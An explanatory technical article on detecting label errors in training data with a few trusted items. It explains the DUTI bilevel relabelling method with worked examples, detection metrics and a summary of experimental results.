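# Finding Mislabelled Training Examples with a Small Set of Trusted Items

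## Label errors, trusted items and retraining

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a job applicant's record, with a label, such as the name of the object in it or the hiring decision. A classifier predicts one label from a fixed list, and a regressor predicts a number. People usually supply the labels, directly or through software, and some are wrong. A label error is a training label that differs from the one a careful expert would give.

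Label errors are common even in standard datasets. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation images of ImageNet-1k, a leading image-recognition benchmark, and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). Larson and Leach report an error rate of about 10.5% among 400,000 scanned documents (*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, 2026). Some errors are data-entry mistakes. Others arise because the judgement is subjective or the labeller lacked the information needed to decide (Brodley and Friedl, *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, 2011).

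Checking every example takes a lot of work. For the RVL-CDIP audit, seven volunteer undergraduates worked through the documents over roughly two years. Carefully checking a few dozen examples is often practical, and examples that pass such a check are called trusted items. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, noted that many earlier methods assumed no trustworthy source of labels, and showed that a small trusted subset makes training considerably more robust to bad labels. Trusted items can also help locate the errors. If a model trained on the full dataset gets trusted items wrong, one can look for the training labels that would have to change for a retrained model to get them right.

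### How training works

A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as $\theta$. For each training example $(x_i, y_i)$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, a loss function $\ell(x_i, y_i, \theta)$ measures how badly the model's prediction fits the label. The usual loss in regression is the squared difference between prediction and label, and in classification it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so the loss is large when the model confidently contradicts a label.

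The learner, meaning the procedure that turns a labelled dataset into a model, looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss plus a penalty:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \big[ L(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta) \big], \qquad L(\theta) = \frac{\ell(x_1, y_1, \theta) + \dots + \ell(x_n, y_n, \theta)}{n}$$

Here $L$ is the average of the loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training examples. The regulariser $\Omega$ penalises extreme parameter values, which discourages the model from fitting single examples too closely, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The trusted loss is the average of $\ell$ over the trusted items.

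The gradient of the training objective at a given $\theta$ lists its slope for each parameter, which is how fast the objective rises when that parameter increases slightly. At a smooth minimum every slope is zero. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which give the rate at which each slope changes as each parameter varies. At a minimum, a large second derivative means that the objective rises steeply on either side, so the minimum is hard to shift.

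A small model shows why both the gradient and the Hessian matter for finding label errors. Suppose it predicts the same number $\theta$ for every input, with mean squared loss and no regulariser, and the training labels are 2, 4 and 6. The best $\theta$ is their average, 4. Changing the label 6 to 9 changes the gradient at the old solution from 0 to −2. The Hessian is 2. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian and reversing the sign gives a step of +1, which matches the new average of 5. The calculation predicts the result of retraining without retraining. It is exact here because the objective is a parabola, but only approximate for most other losses.

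The step requires an invertible Hessian. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, therefore consider only learners with a strongly convex objective, which has a single minimum and an invertible Hessian there. Deep neural networks are not guaranteed to have these properties. The direct alternative is to leave out one example at a time, retrain, and compare the results, which takes $n$ training runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, survey the many approximations that researchers have developed to avoid this many runs.

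### Random errors and systematic errors

Much of the older work on label errors treats them as outliers, points that do not fit the pattern of the rest. In an example from Hammoudeh and Lowd, most of the data lie on the line $y = 2x$, but a single point sits at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$, where the line would give 10. That point shifts the least-squares fit so far that the fitted line predicts all the labels badly. A natural test is to suspect the example with the largest gap between label and prediction. Statisticians showed long ago that this example is the most likely outlier only under particular assumptions about how outliers arise.

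An outlier test suits random errors, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, much better than systematic errors, where the wrong labels follow a pattern and so agree with one another. *Assessing the Quality of the Datasets by Identifying Mislabeled Samples* (2021) simulates both kinds on image datasets. It creates random errors by drawing a wrong class at random, and systematic errors by relabelling some members of each class as the next class on the list. With 100 classes and 20% errors, the random method gives any particular wrong label to about 0.2% of a class, whereas the systematic method gives the same wrong label to 20% of the class, which is enough for a model to start learning it.

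Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared random and systematic label errors on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They corrupted 20% of the training labels, trained a network, and ranked the examples by their loss at the end of training. They then flagged the top-ranked examples as suspected label errors, flagging as many as there were actual errors. This missed 12.6% of the random errors and 49.3% of the systematic ones. A score that averages the network's predictions over the whole of training missed only 9.5% and 17.7%. So detectors that work without trusted items can sometimes find systematic errors. In this test, though, four in five labels in every class were still correct, so the network had a correct majority to learn from.

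Label errors in real data can be harder to find. In RVL-CDIP, they cluster along category boundaries that nobody had defined. About 31% of the documents labelled as letters are mislabelled, and of the 3,878 that reviewers could move to another category, 83.9% were memos. Larson and Leach tried confident learning, a widely used method that compares each label with the probabilities predicted by a model not trained on that example. The model had learned the mistaken convention from the rest of the data and gave the wrong labels high probabilities.

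Brodley and Friedl observe that if one mechanism labelled the whole dataset, any held-out part contains the same systematic errors, so high accuracy on it may only mean that the model has fitted those errors well. Evidence of a systematic error has to come from outside the labelling process that made it, and trusted items are one source.

### The hiring example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented case set in the world of Harry Potter. Each training example is a graduate of Hogwarts, the school of magic, described by two numbers. Magical heritage runs from 0 for a child of non-magical parents (a "muggle-born") to 1 for a "pure-blood", and education runs from 0 for a student who failed to 1 for the best. The label records whether the Ministry of Magic hired the graduate. A fair decision would depend only on whether education exceeds 0.5, but the Ministry has a history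 of turning down well-educated muggle-borns. In a plot with heritage on the horizontal axis and education on the vertical axis, the wrong labels fill the upper left corner.

None of these labels looks odd beside its neighbours, because a well-educated muggle-born whom the Ministry rejected sits among others it also rejected. A classifier trained on the records draws its boundary around that corner of the data and reproduces the bias.

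Suppose the right decision is also known for two more students, who serve as the trusted items. If the classifier gets one of them wrong, and nothing else is wrong with the learner or the data, some of the training labels must be wrong. Changing a single rejection to "hired" may not be enough, because the neighbouring rejections pull the boundary back, but changing every label would be far more than is needed. Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm called DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), which looks for the smallest relabelling that brings the retrained model into agreement with the trusted items. It assumes that most of the original labels are right, and relies on the learner to carry the correction from the two students to others like them.

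A trusted item helps to expose a systematic error only if the error changes the model's prediction for that item. Suppose the two trusted items were a pure-blood with perfect education, whom the Ministry should hire, and a pure-blood who failed school, whom it should not. Both labels would be correct, but the biased classifier already predicts both, so they wouldn't help to expose its bias.

### Why not train on the trusted items alone?

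Two students provide too little data to learn from. Many boundaries separate one hired student from one rejected student, and if the two also differ in heritage, an ordinary learner will tilt its boundary so that heritage affects its predictions. The other records, though flawed, still contain most of the information about where the boundary should be.

The number of trusted items needed depends on what the model has already learned. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared methods for learning from noisy labels with training directly on the clean examples that those methods used only for tuning. The tests used eight language datasets and a language model already trained on large amounts of text. With fewer than five clean examples per class, one of the strongest noisy-label methods did better than direct training. From about ten per class, direct training did better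 on most of the text classification tasks. For finding names in text, direct training needed more clean data to do better, 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on another.

This is a serious objection for anyone who only wants an accurate model. It matters less when the aim is to find the errors themselves, as in an audit of past hiring decisions, or when other people will keep using the dataset. Even then, a model trained on the trusted items could flag records whose labels differ from its predictions, so a more elaborate method is only worthwhile if it finds errors that this simple one misses.

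### What to do with a suspect label

A person can inspect each flagged example and decide whether its label is wrong. This is the safest course, because some correct labels look wrong. Brodley and Friedl warn that a true exception to a general rule can look exactly like a labelling mistake, and that removing it takes away something the model needed to learn. Inspection is slow, so the number of examples that can be checked is usually limited by how many somebody has time to read.

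A program can instead flip the label, replacing it with the one the method suggests. With two classes there is only one alternative, but with more the method must also choose the right class. Flipping cannot correct an example that belongs to none of the classes. About half of the errors in RVL-CDIP were documents that fitted none of the 16 categories.

The remaining option is to down-weight the example, multiplying its loss by a number below one so that it counts for less in training. A weight of zero removes it. Pickler and colleagues note that removal can help even when detection is imperfect, because wrong labels often do more harm than losing the data. But down-weighting doesn't supply a corrected label. In the hiring example, removing the rejected muggle-borns leaves the learner with few records of similar applicants, so it must extrapolate from the rest of the data.

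### Measuring how well a method finds errors

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong, and a method flags 80 examples.

| | Label wrong | Label correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 52 | 868 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong, here 48 out of 80, or 60%. Recall is the share of all wrong labels that the method flagged, here 48 out of 100, or 48%. Flagging more examples usually raises recall and lowers precision.

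Enrichment is the error rate among flagged examples divided by the error rate among randomly chosen ones. Here it is 60% divided by 10%, or 6, so an inspector who checks flagged examples finds six times as many errors per hour as one who checks random ones. Enrichment cannot exceed 10 in a dataset with 10% errors, or 2.5 in one with 40% errors, so figures from datasets with different error rates are hard to compare.

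*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) links these quantities with the formula $\theta = \pi c / f$, where $\theta$ is precision (no longer model parameters), $\pi$ is the error rate of the whole dataset, $c$ is recall and $f$ is the share of examples flagged. In the example, precision is 0.10 × 0.48 / 0.08 = 0.60. Guo applied the formula to the ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of these, 61% had a wrong label, about 5.5 times the rate of 11.1% among all images. But they made up only 3.8% of the set, so by the formula they contained only about a fifth of the wrong labels.

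Many methods give every example a suspicion score but do not specify how many to flag. Researchers often report the AUC for these methods, which is the area under the curve that plots the share of wrong labels caught against the share of correct labels flagged. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

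A ranking can have a high AUC and still place many correct labels at the top of the list. Suppose that in the same dataset 45 of the 900 correct labels score higher than all the wrong ones, and the other 855 score lower. The AUC is 0.95, yet the first 45 examples the inspector opens contain no errors. In a dataset of 100,000 labels with 1% wrong, the same AUC could put 4,950 correct labels ahead of the first error. *Neural Relation Graph* (2023) cautions for this reason that AUC tends to look optimistic when errors are rare. The problem also occurs, less severely, when errors are common. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.967 to 0.998 for confident learning on several label sets, but a precision of 0.76 in a test where about a fifth of the labels were wrong, which means roughly one in four flagged labels was correct.

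## Finding the smallest relabelling that makes the retrained model agree

DUTI looks for the smallest change to the training labels that makes the retrained model agree with the trusted items. It flags each example whose label changes as a suspected error and suggests the new label as the correction.

### Inputs and ideal problem

Zhang and colleagues' method, DUTI, takes a training set, a set of trusted items and the learner $A$. The training set has inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, which may be numbers or classes. The trusted items have inputs $\tilde X$ and labels $\tilde Y$, and an expert may attach a confidence $c \geq 0$ to each item. The trusted items need not be a random sample, and Zhang and colleagues assume there are too few of them to train a good model. DUTI needs the learner because it must compute how the model would change if the labels changed.

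In its ideal form the problem is:

$$\min_{Y'} \ \text{distance}(Y', Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f = A(X, Y'), \quad f(\tilde X) = \tilde Y, \quad f(X) = Y'$$

Here $Y'$ is the new set of labels and $f$ is the model that the learner produces from it. The condition $f(\tilde X) = \tilde Y$ requires $f$ to predict every trusted label correctly. The condition $f(X) = Y'$, called self-consistency, requires $f$ to predict the new training labels as well.

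There are too many relabellings to try them all. With 1,000 examples in two classes, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to change exactly ten labels, and each would need its own training run. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) addresses the narrower task of finding the fewest labels whose change would flip one prediction. It also calls retraining for every subset impractical, and instead estimates the effects of relabelling. DUTI replaces the search with a continuous problem.

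### A dataset with three points

Suppose the learner fits the line $y = \theta x$ by least squares, with no regulariser, to three examples at $x = 1, 2, 3$. The solution is

$$\theta = \frac{y_1 + 2y_2 + 3y_3}{14}$$

The correct labels are 1, 2 and 3, which give $\theta = 1$. The single trusted item has $x = 2$ and label 2, so the model agrees with it only if $\theta = 1$.

Suppose first that the training labels are 1, 2 and −3. The fit gives $\theta = -4/14 = -0.286$, which predicts −0.57 for the trusted item. To reach $\theta = 1$, the sum in the numerator must rise by 18. Changing only one label would mean raising the first by 18, the second by 9 or the third by 6. The smallest of these changes turns −3 into 3, which is the right correction. An outlier test that picks the label furthest from its prediction would fail here, because the gaps are 1.29, 2.57 and −2.14, and the largest belongs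 to the second label, which is correct.

If the labels are instead −1, 2 and 3, the fit gives $\theta = 12/14 = 0.857$, and the numerator must rise by 2 to give $\theta = 1$. Raising the first label by 2 would do this and correct the error, but so would raising the third by only 2/3, which leaves the error uncorrected. A search for the smallest total change that satisfies the trusted item therefore alters a correct label instead of the wrong one. Minimizing the number of changed labels would not help, since either repair changes just one.

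The method picks the third label in both cases because that label has the most effect on the fit. Changing the third label by one unit moves the prediction for the trusted item by 3/7, compared with 1/7 for the first. These numbers depend only on the inputs, so the method would pick the third label whichever label was wrong.

In *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu introduced a forerunner of DUTI that minimises the squared error on the mispredicted items plus a penalty on the total change to the labels. It has no self-consistency requirement. They showed that, for least squares in general, the best fix for a single wrong prediction changes only the training label with the largest effect on that prediction. They interpreted the size of this effect as a measure of similarity between the training item and the failed test item.

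That can still be a useful hint for a person. *Debugging Machine Learning* (2016), by the same three researchers, describes a case from Bing's spelling corrector. After retraining on new data, the corrector gave a high score to shortening "Portland or" to "Portland", although "or" stood for Oregon. The tool returned a few influential training items, and three of the five listed had the wrong label. In one, shortening "Cascadia,OR" to "cascadia" was labelled perfect. The developers traced the wrong labels to an error in processing one training file, and fixing the file corrected the prediction and improved the model overall. Here people did the generalising, by recognising what the wrong labels had in common, whereas DUTI is meant to automate more of that step.

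### The relaxed objective

For regression, Zhang and colleagues write each new label as $y_i + \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the change. They then turn the requirements of the ideal problem into costs:

$$\min_{\delta} \ \underbrace{T(\theta)}_{\text{trusted loss}} + \underbrace{L(\delta, \theta)}_{\text{self-consistency}} + \underbrace{\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|}_{\text{penalty}}$$

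The first two terms are averages over the trusted items and over the relabelled training set:

$$T(\theta) = \frac{c_1\,\ell(\tilde x_1, \tilde y_1, \theta) + \dots + c_m\,\ell(\tilde x_m, \tilde y_m, \theta)}{m}, \qquad L(\delta, \theta) = \frac{\ell(x_1, y_1 + \delta_1, \theta) + \dots + \ell(x_n, y_n + \delta_n, \theta)}{n}$$

Here $\theta$ must be the result of training on the changed labels:

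$$\theta = \arg\min_{\beta} \ \big[ L(\delta, \beta) + \lambda\,\Omega(\beta) \big]$$

There are $m$ trusted items and $n$ training examples. The trusted loss is now weighted by the confidences, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for changing a label. This is a bilevel problem because its objective depends on the result of another optimisation, the training of the model. The trusted items appear only in the outer objective. The learner never trains on them, so DUTI can improve the trusted loss only by changing training labels.

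For some learners, the exact version has no useful solution. Ridge regression, for example, shrinks its predictions towards zero, so it can't reproduce its training labels exactly unless they are all zero. The relaxed objective requires only a close match.

The penalty adds up the absolute changes to the labels instead of counting changed labels. Each label's contribution to a count would jump from 0 to 1 as soon as the label moved and then stay flat, so its slope couldn't guide the optimiser. The absolute value rises steadily on either side of a kink at zero. Because of the kink, a label stays exactly where it was unless moving it reduces the rest of the objective by more than it increases the penalty, and most $\delta_i$ are exactly zero.

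Self-consistency resolves the second three-point case. Raising the first label by 2 gives the labels 1, 2 and 3, which the model fits perfectly. Only the penalty remains, at $2\gamma/3$. Raising the third label by 2/3 gives −1, 2 and 3.67. The model misses the first of these by 2 and the third by 0.67, for an average squared error of 1.48, and the penalty adds $0.22\gamma$. The first repair is cheaper whenever

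$$0.67\gamma < 1.48 + 0.22\gamma, \quad \text{that is, whenever } \gamma < 3.33$$

At a higher price, the smaller change wins again.

In a larger dataset, the same term lets a correction spread. Suppose DUTI changes one rejected muggle-born in the hiring example to "hired", and the retrained model moves towards hiring similar students. Their old labels then fit the model less well, which increases the term. Changing those labels too removes the mismatch and moves the model further. But each change also adds to the penalty, so the correction spreads only as long as it reduces the mismatch by more than it increases the penalty.

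Without the trusted loss, the remaining terms would act much like an outlier test. For squared loss and a fixed model, minimizing these terms changes exactly those labels that lie more than $\gamma/2$ from their predictions. DUTI can therefore flag labels unrelated to the trusted items. The confidences $c_i$ control the weight of the trusted loss relative to the other terms, and Zhang and colleagues set them all to 100 in their experiments.

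### From two problems to one gradient

A gradient method needs the slope of the objective with respect to every $\delta_i$, but changing a label also changes $\theta$ through training. Measuring this effect by retraining once for each label would take $n$ training runs per step.

DUTI avoids this by using the fact that training ends where the slope of the training objective is zero. Since that objective is strongly convex, only one point meets this condition, so an equation can replace the whole inner problem:

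$$g(\delta, \theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\delta, \theta) + \lambda\nabla_\theta\Omega(\theta) = 0$$

Now change the labels slightly. The model must move so that $g$ remains zero, which means that the direct effect of the labels on $g$ and the effect of the moving parameters must cancel:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \delta} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\,J = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad J = \frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\delta} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial\delta}$$

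The table $J$ gives the rate at which each parameter moves as each label changes. The matrix $\partial g/\partial\theta$ is the Hessian of the training objective, which DUTI assumes is invertible. The implicit function theorem justifies the step, because it guarantees that under these conditions the equation $g = 0$ defines $\theta$ as a smooth function of $\delta$ near the current solution, even when nobody can write a formula for it.

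In the three-point example, $\partial g/\partial\theta$ is 28/3 and $\partial g/\partial\delta_i$ is $-2x_i/3$. The formula gives $J_i = x_i/14$, which agrees with the closed-form solution for $\theta$.

Zhang and colleagues then obtain the gradient of the whole objective, $O_\gamma$, by the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\delta O_\gamma = J^\top\nabla_\theta T + \frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta} + J^\top\nabla_\theta L + \frac{\gamma}{n}\,\text{sgn}(\delta)$$

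The derivative $\partial L/\partial\delta$ keeps the model fixed, and $\text{sgn}(\delta)$ contains the sign of each change. The term $J^\top\nabla_\theta T$ describes how a label affects the trusted loss by changing the model's parameters. By itself, at the original labels and with every confidence set to 1, this term is the influence function, a first-order estimate that needs no relabelling search. Self-consistency contributes two terms, $\partial L/\partial\delta$ because a label affects its own loss directly, and $J^\top\nabla_\theta L$ because it also affects every training loss by changing the parameters. At the solution, the optimality condition makes the average training gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ equal to $-\lambda\nabla_\theta\Omega(\theta)$, so the second term is zero if there is no regulariser.

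These are the slopes, excluding the penalty, for the labels −1, 2 and 3 before any change. A negative value means that raising the label lowers the objective.

| | First label (−1) | Second label (2) | Third label (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted loss, $c = 1$ | −0.082 | −0.163 | −0.245 |
| Self-consistency | −1.238 | 0.190 | 0.286 |
| Total, $c = 1$ | −1.320 | 0.027 | 0.041 |
| Total, $c = 100$ | −9.401 | −16.136 | −24.204 |

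The trusted loss alone always favours the third label, which is correct, while self-consistency favours the first. Self-consistency dominates at a confidence of 1, but at a confidence of 100 the trusted loss outweighs it and the slope is steepest at the third label.

To avoid building $J$ in full, a computer can add up the gradients with respect to $\theta$, solve one linear system with the Hessian, and multiply the result by $\partial g/\partial\delta$. But each iteration still requires training the model on the current labels, and Zhang and colleagues report that this repeated training takes most of the time. One iteration can take minutes on a large dataset, and in 2018 their implementation could handle training sets of thousands of examples. Researchers are still working on ways to correct labels by bilevel optimisation that need less computation, including *Efficient Bilevel Optimization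 for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning* (2026).

### Kernel ridge regression turns the problem into a lasso

Zhang and colleagues can skip implicit differentiation for kernel ridge regression, one of the two learners in their experiments. It predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs, measured by a function called the kernel. Their RBF kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, which lets the model fit curves.

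Let $K$ hold the similarities among the training inputs, and $\tilde K$ those between the trusted inputs and the training inputs. Training has the closed-form solution

$$\alpha = (K + n\lambda I)^{-1}(y + \delta)$$

where $\alpha$ contains the weights and $I$ is the identity matrix. The weights are linear in $\delta$, and so are the predictions. In the longer version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues substitute this solution into the objective and define

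$$A = \tilde K (K + n\lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad B = K(K + n\lambda I)^{-1} - I$$

In this formula $A$ is a matrix and no longer the learner. It converts training labels into predictions for the trusted items, and $B$ converts them into the gaps between the model's training predictions and the labels. With equal confidences $c$, the objective becomes

$$\min_\delta \ \frac{c}{m}\,\big\|A\delta - (\tilde y - Ay)\big\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\big\|B\delta + By\big\|^2 + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|$$

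This is a lasso, the standard method for fitting a linear model with few non-zero coefficients. Here the coefficients are the changes to the labels. The vector $\tilde y - Ay$ contains the original model's errors on the trusted items, and the lasso fits these errors using only a few label changes.

The problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The self-consistency term also makes the solution unique. There are usually far fewer trusted items than labels, so many different label changes would give the same predictions on the trusted items. But $B$ is invertible whenever $\lambda > 0$, so the quadratic part of the objective curves upward in every direction.

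### Soft labels for classification

A class label such as "hired" or "not hired" cannot change by small amounts, so a gradient-based search cannot adjust it directly. DUTI therefore lets an example belong partly to several classes during the search. With three classes, the soft label (0.7, 0.3, 0) makes the example count as 0.7 of a member of class 1 and 0.3 of a member of class 2.

In the classification version, $\delta_i$ denotes the whole new soft label of example $i$, and no longer a difference. Its entries $\delta_{ij}$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The original label corresponds to a 1 for the given class and 0 elsewhere. The objective becomes

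$$\min_{\delta} \ T(\theta) + L(\delta, \theta) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\big[(1 - \delta_{1,y_1}) + \dots + (1 - \delta_{n,y_n})\big]$$

The trusted loss $T$ keeps its form. In $L$, each example now contributes its loss under every class, weighted by its soft label:

$$\delta_{i1}\,\ell(x_i, 1, \theta) + \dots + \delta_{ik}\,\ell(x_i, k, \theta)$$

where $k$ is the number of classes. The learner trains on the same weighted losses. The penalty charges for the weight that has left the original class, so the soft label above costs 0.3 units if the original class was 1.

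DUTI flags an example only when another class has more weight than the original one, and it suggests that class as the correction. With two classes, more than half of the weight must move for a flag, but with three or more, the original class can lose most of its weight without the example being flagged. For instance, if the original class keeps 0.4 and two others have 0.35 and 0.25, the original class still has the most weight.

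For a fixed model and the usual logarithmic loss, the self-consistency and penalty terms move an example to the class with the highest predicted probability if that probability is more than $e^\gamma$ times that of the original class (about 2.7 times at $\gamma = 1$). In the full problem, moving the weight also retrains the model, so the trusted items can change which class has the highest predicted probability.

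The gradient follows from the same optimality condition and implicit function theorem. Zhang and colleagues use kernel logistic regression, the classification counterpart of kernel ridge regression. Its Hessian doesn't depend on the labels, which simplifies the formula. But the model has one parameter for each pair of training example and class, so 1,000 examples and 10 classes give 10,000 parameters and a Hessian with 100 million entries. The problem also no longer has the lasso form, so a gradient method isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution.

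### Choosing the penalty and ranking the flags

The right price $\gamma$ depends on how many labels are wrong, which the user does not know. DUTI asks instead for an inspection budget $b$, the number of flagged examples that the expert is willing to check. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the original labels and a high $\gamma$.
2. Halve $\gamma$ and solve the objective again, starting from the previous solution.
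3. Record which examples the new solution flags. In regression, these are all examples with $\delta_i \neq 0$.
4. Add them to the flags from earlier rounds. If the total is still within the budget, return to step 2.

Lowering the penalty on label changes usually flags more examples, but an example can also drop out when the lower penalty allows a better explanation. DUTI keeps such examples on the list. It ranks all flagged examples by the round in which they first appeared, breaking ties by the size of the change, largest first. To save time, DUTI starts each round from the previous solution. It also uses $J$ to predict the new parameters before it retrains.

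For regression, Zhang and colleagues set the starting penalty weight to the largest absolute slope of the unpenalised objective at the original labels. They describe this as the largest weight at which any label changes. But the objective divides the penalty by $n$, the number of training examples, so the largest such weight is $n$ times higher. With 1,000 examples, their rule skips about ten halvings of the weight. The first round may then flag many examples at once, ranked only by how much their labels change.

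Running DUTI on the labels −1, 2 and 3 shows how much the confidence $c$ matters. With $c = 1$, the penalty weight starts at 1.32 and is 0.66 in the first round. The solution raises the first label by 1.67, to 0.67, and leaves the others unchanged, so DUTI flags only the wrong label. The suggested value falls short of the correct 1 because the penalty shrinks every change a little.

With $c = 100$, the starting price is 24.2, and the rounds go differently:

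| Round | $\gamma$ | Change to first label (wrong) | Change to third label (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.10 | 0 | +0.55 |
| 2 | 6.05 | +0.17 | +0.55 |
| 3 | 3.03 | +1.08 | +0.27 |
| 4 | 1.51 | +1.54 | +0.14 |

As $\gamma$ falls, the solution approaches the right correction. But the third label was flagged first, so it ranks highest, and an expert with time to check only one example would check one that is correctly labelled. Self-consistency fixes the solution at small $\gamma$ but not the order of the flags. Ranking the labels by the size of their changes in round 3 would have given the right order. An example with three points can't show how often this happens in practice, but DUTI outputs both the ranking and the changes, so a user can easily compare the ranking with the changes in the later rounds.

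The expert then inspects the list, and confirmed labels can become trusted items for another run. *Interactive Correction of Mislabeled Training Data* builds on this kind of loop with DataDebugger, a visual tool in which users verify items and a procedure borrowed from DUTI propagates their corrections to other examples.

### When the smallest relabelling is the right one

The DUTI paper doesn't guarantee that the flagged labels are the wrong ones. Zhang, Zhu and Loh (2020) give such a guarantee for a related method in *Provable Training Set Debugging for Linear Regression*. They fit a linear model to the training set and the trusted items together, and give each training label its own correction term, penalised by its absolute value. Because the model trains on the trusted items directly, there is no inner retraining problem to solve. They also show that the method is equivalent to using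 the Huber loss instead of the squared loss on the training set. The Huber loss grows only linearly for large errors, which limits the influence of any single label.

The method finds all the wrong labels and no others under three conditions. The model must not be able to fit the errors completely, because then they would not show up in the residuals. The errors must not distort the residuals of the correct labels too strongly. And each error must be large compared with the ordinary noise, by a factor that grows slowly with the number of examples. Trusted items can relax all three conditions. Giving them more weight always helps with the first two, but it can increase how large an error must be for the method to detect it.

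Zhang, Zhu and Loh also start with a high penalty and repeatedly halve it, but they use the data to decide when to stop. After each round they remove the flagged examples, refit the model to the rest and look at the largest remaining residual. If it is small enough compared with the median residual, they conclude that no errors are left. Under further assumptions, including that fewer than half the labels are wrong and that the training set is large relative to the number of features, this procedure finds the right penalty with high probability. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $n$. DUTI instead uses its budget to stop once the expert has enough examples to read, whether or not errors remain.

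Even without noise, the smallest relabelling can be wrong if the trusted items leave part of the model undetermined. Take the model $y = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ and a single trusted item with $x_2 = 0$, which doesn't constrain $\theta_2$. Suppose five training examples with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ should all be labelled 0, but three are labelled 1. Changing those three labels to 0 makes the dataset consistent with $\theta_2 = 0$, for a total change of 3. Changing the two correct labels to 1 makes it consistent with $\theta_2 = 1$, for a total change of 2. Both relabellings agree with the trusted item, so the smallest relabelling changes the two correct labels.

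Zhang, Zhu and Loh generalise this into a condition for noise-free data. It concerns shifts in the model that leave its predictions for the trusted items unchanged. If every such shift has less than half of its total effect on any $t$ training labels, the smallest relabelling recovers any set of up to $t$ errors. In the example, the shift in $\theta_2$ affects five labels equally, so two errors are recoverable but three are not. One more trusted item with $x_2 = 1$ would rule out this shift and remove the ambiguity. The method could fail in the same way on the hiring data if no trusted item constrains the model's predictions for well-educated muggle-borns.

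## How well the relabelling search worked, and when it flags correct labels

Zhang and colleagues knew of no public dataset that recorded which labels were wrong and what they should have been. They therefore tested DUTI on data in which they could define the errors themselves. Besides the hiring example, they ran four experiments:

| Experiment | Training examples | Trusted items | Errors | Error rate |
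|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Loan | 340 | 40 | 96 | 28% |
| Adult Income | 1,000 | 40 | 218 | 22% |
| Handwritten digits | 400 | 160 | 133 | 33% |
| Sine curve (regression) | 100 | 3 | 24 | 24% |

With error rates this high, even a perfect method could reach an enrichment of only 3 to 4.6.

### The baselines and the results

Zhang and colleagues compared DUTI with three other methods. The influence function ranks labels by their estimated effect on the loss on the trusted items. The nearest-neighbour method flags a training example if its label differs from that of the closest trusted item, and in regression it flags the examples closest to a trusted item. Label Noise Detection searches for the relabelling that makes similar examples agree as much as possible. It handles only two classes and requires the number of wrong labels in each direction. Users rarely have these numbers, but Zhang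 and colleagues supplied the true ones.

In the hiring example, with a budget of 12, DUTI flagged the rejected muggle-borns in the upper left corner. The influence function and the nearest-neighbour method also flagged some poorly educated students whose labels were correct, and Label Noise Detection flagged one correct label. Over 100 random training sets, DUTI had the best average precision-recall curve.

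DUTI had the best precision-recall curve in both the German Loan and Adult Income tests, but Zhang and colleagues give no numerical values for precision or recall. For the German Loan test, they set aside 620 of the 1,000 loan applicants, all over 25, to train a reference classifier. The training set contained 170 younger and 170 older applicants with their original labels. The trusted items were another 20 younger and 20 older applicants, labelled with the reference classifier's predictions. A training label counted as an error if it differed from the reference classifier's prediction. The Adult Income test followed the same steps, with 2,000 men for the reference classifier, 500 men and 500 women for training, and 20 of each as trusted items.

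For the digits, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on 5,000 clean images and had it label blurred copies of 400 others, to imitate an annotator with poor eyesight. It mislabelled 133. They then gave DUTI the sharp versions with these labels, along with 160 more images with their original labels as trusted items. DUTI and the influence function both found the errors well, though DUTI did slightly better. Its advantage was larger when the method also had to suggest the right digit. DUTI recovered more than half of the 133 correct digits in fewer than 200 attempts.

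That last figure is less impressive as a measure of detection than it sounds, because 200 is half of the training set and checking 200 random images would also find about half of the errors. Choosing the right digit is harder, and guessing among the other nine would succeed for only about seven of those errors. Getting the digit right matters most if a program applies the corrections automatically, because an expert checking each flagged image can supply the digit.

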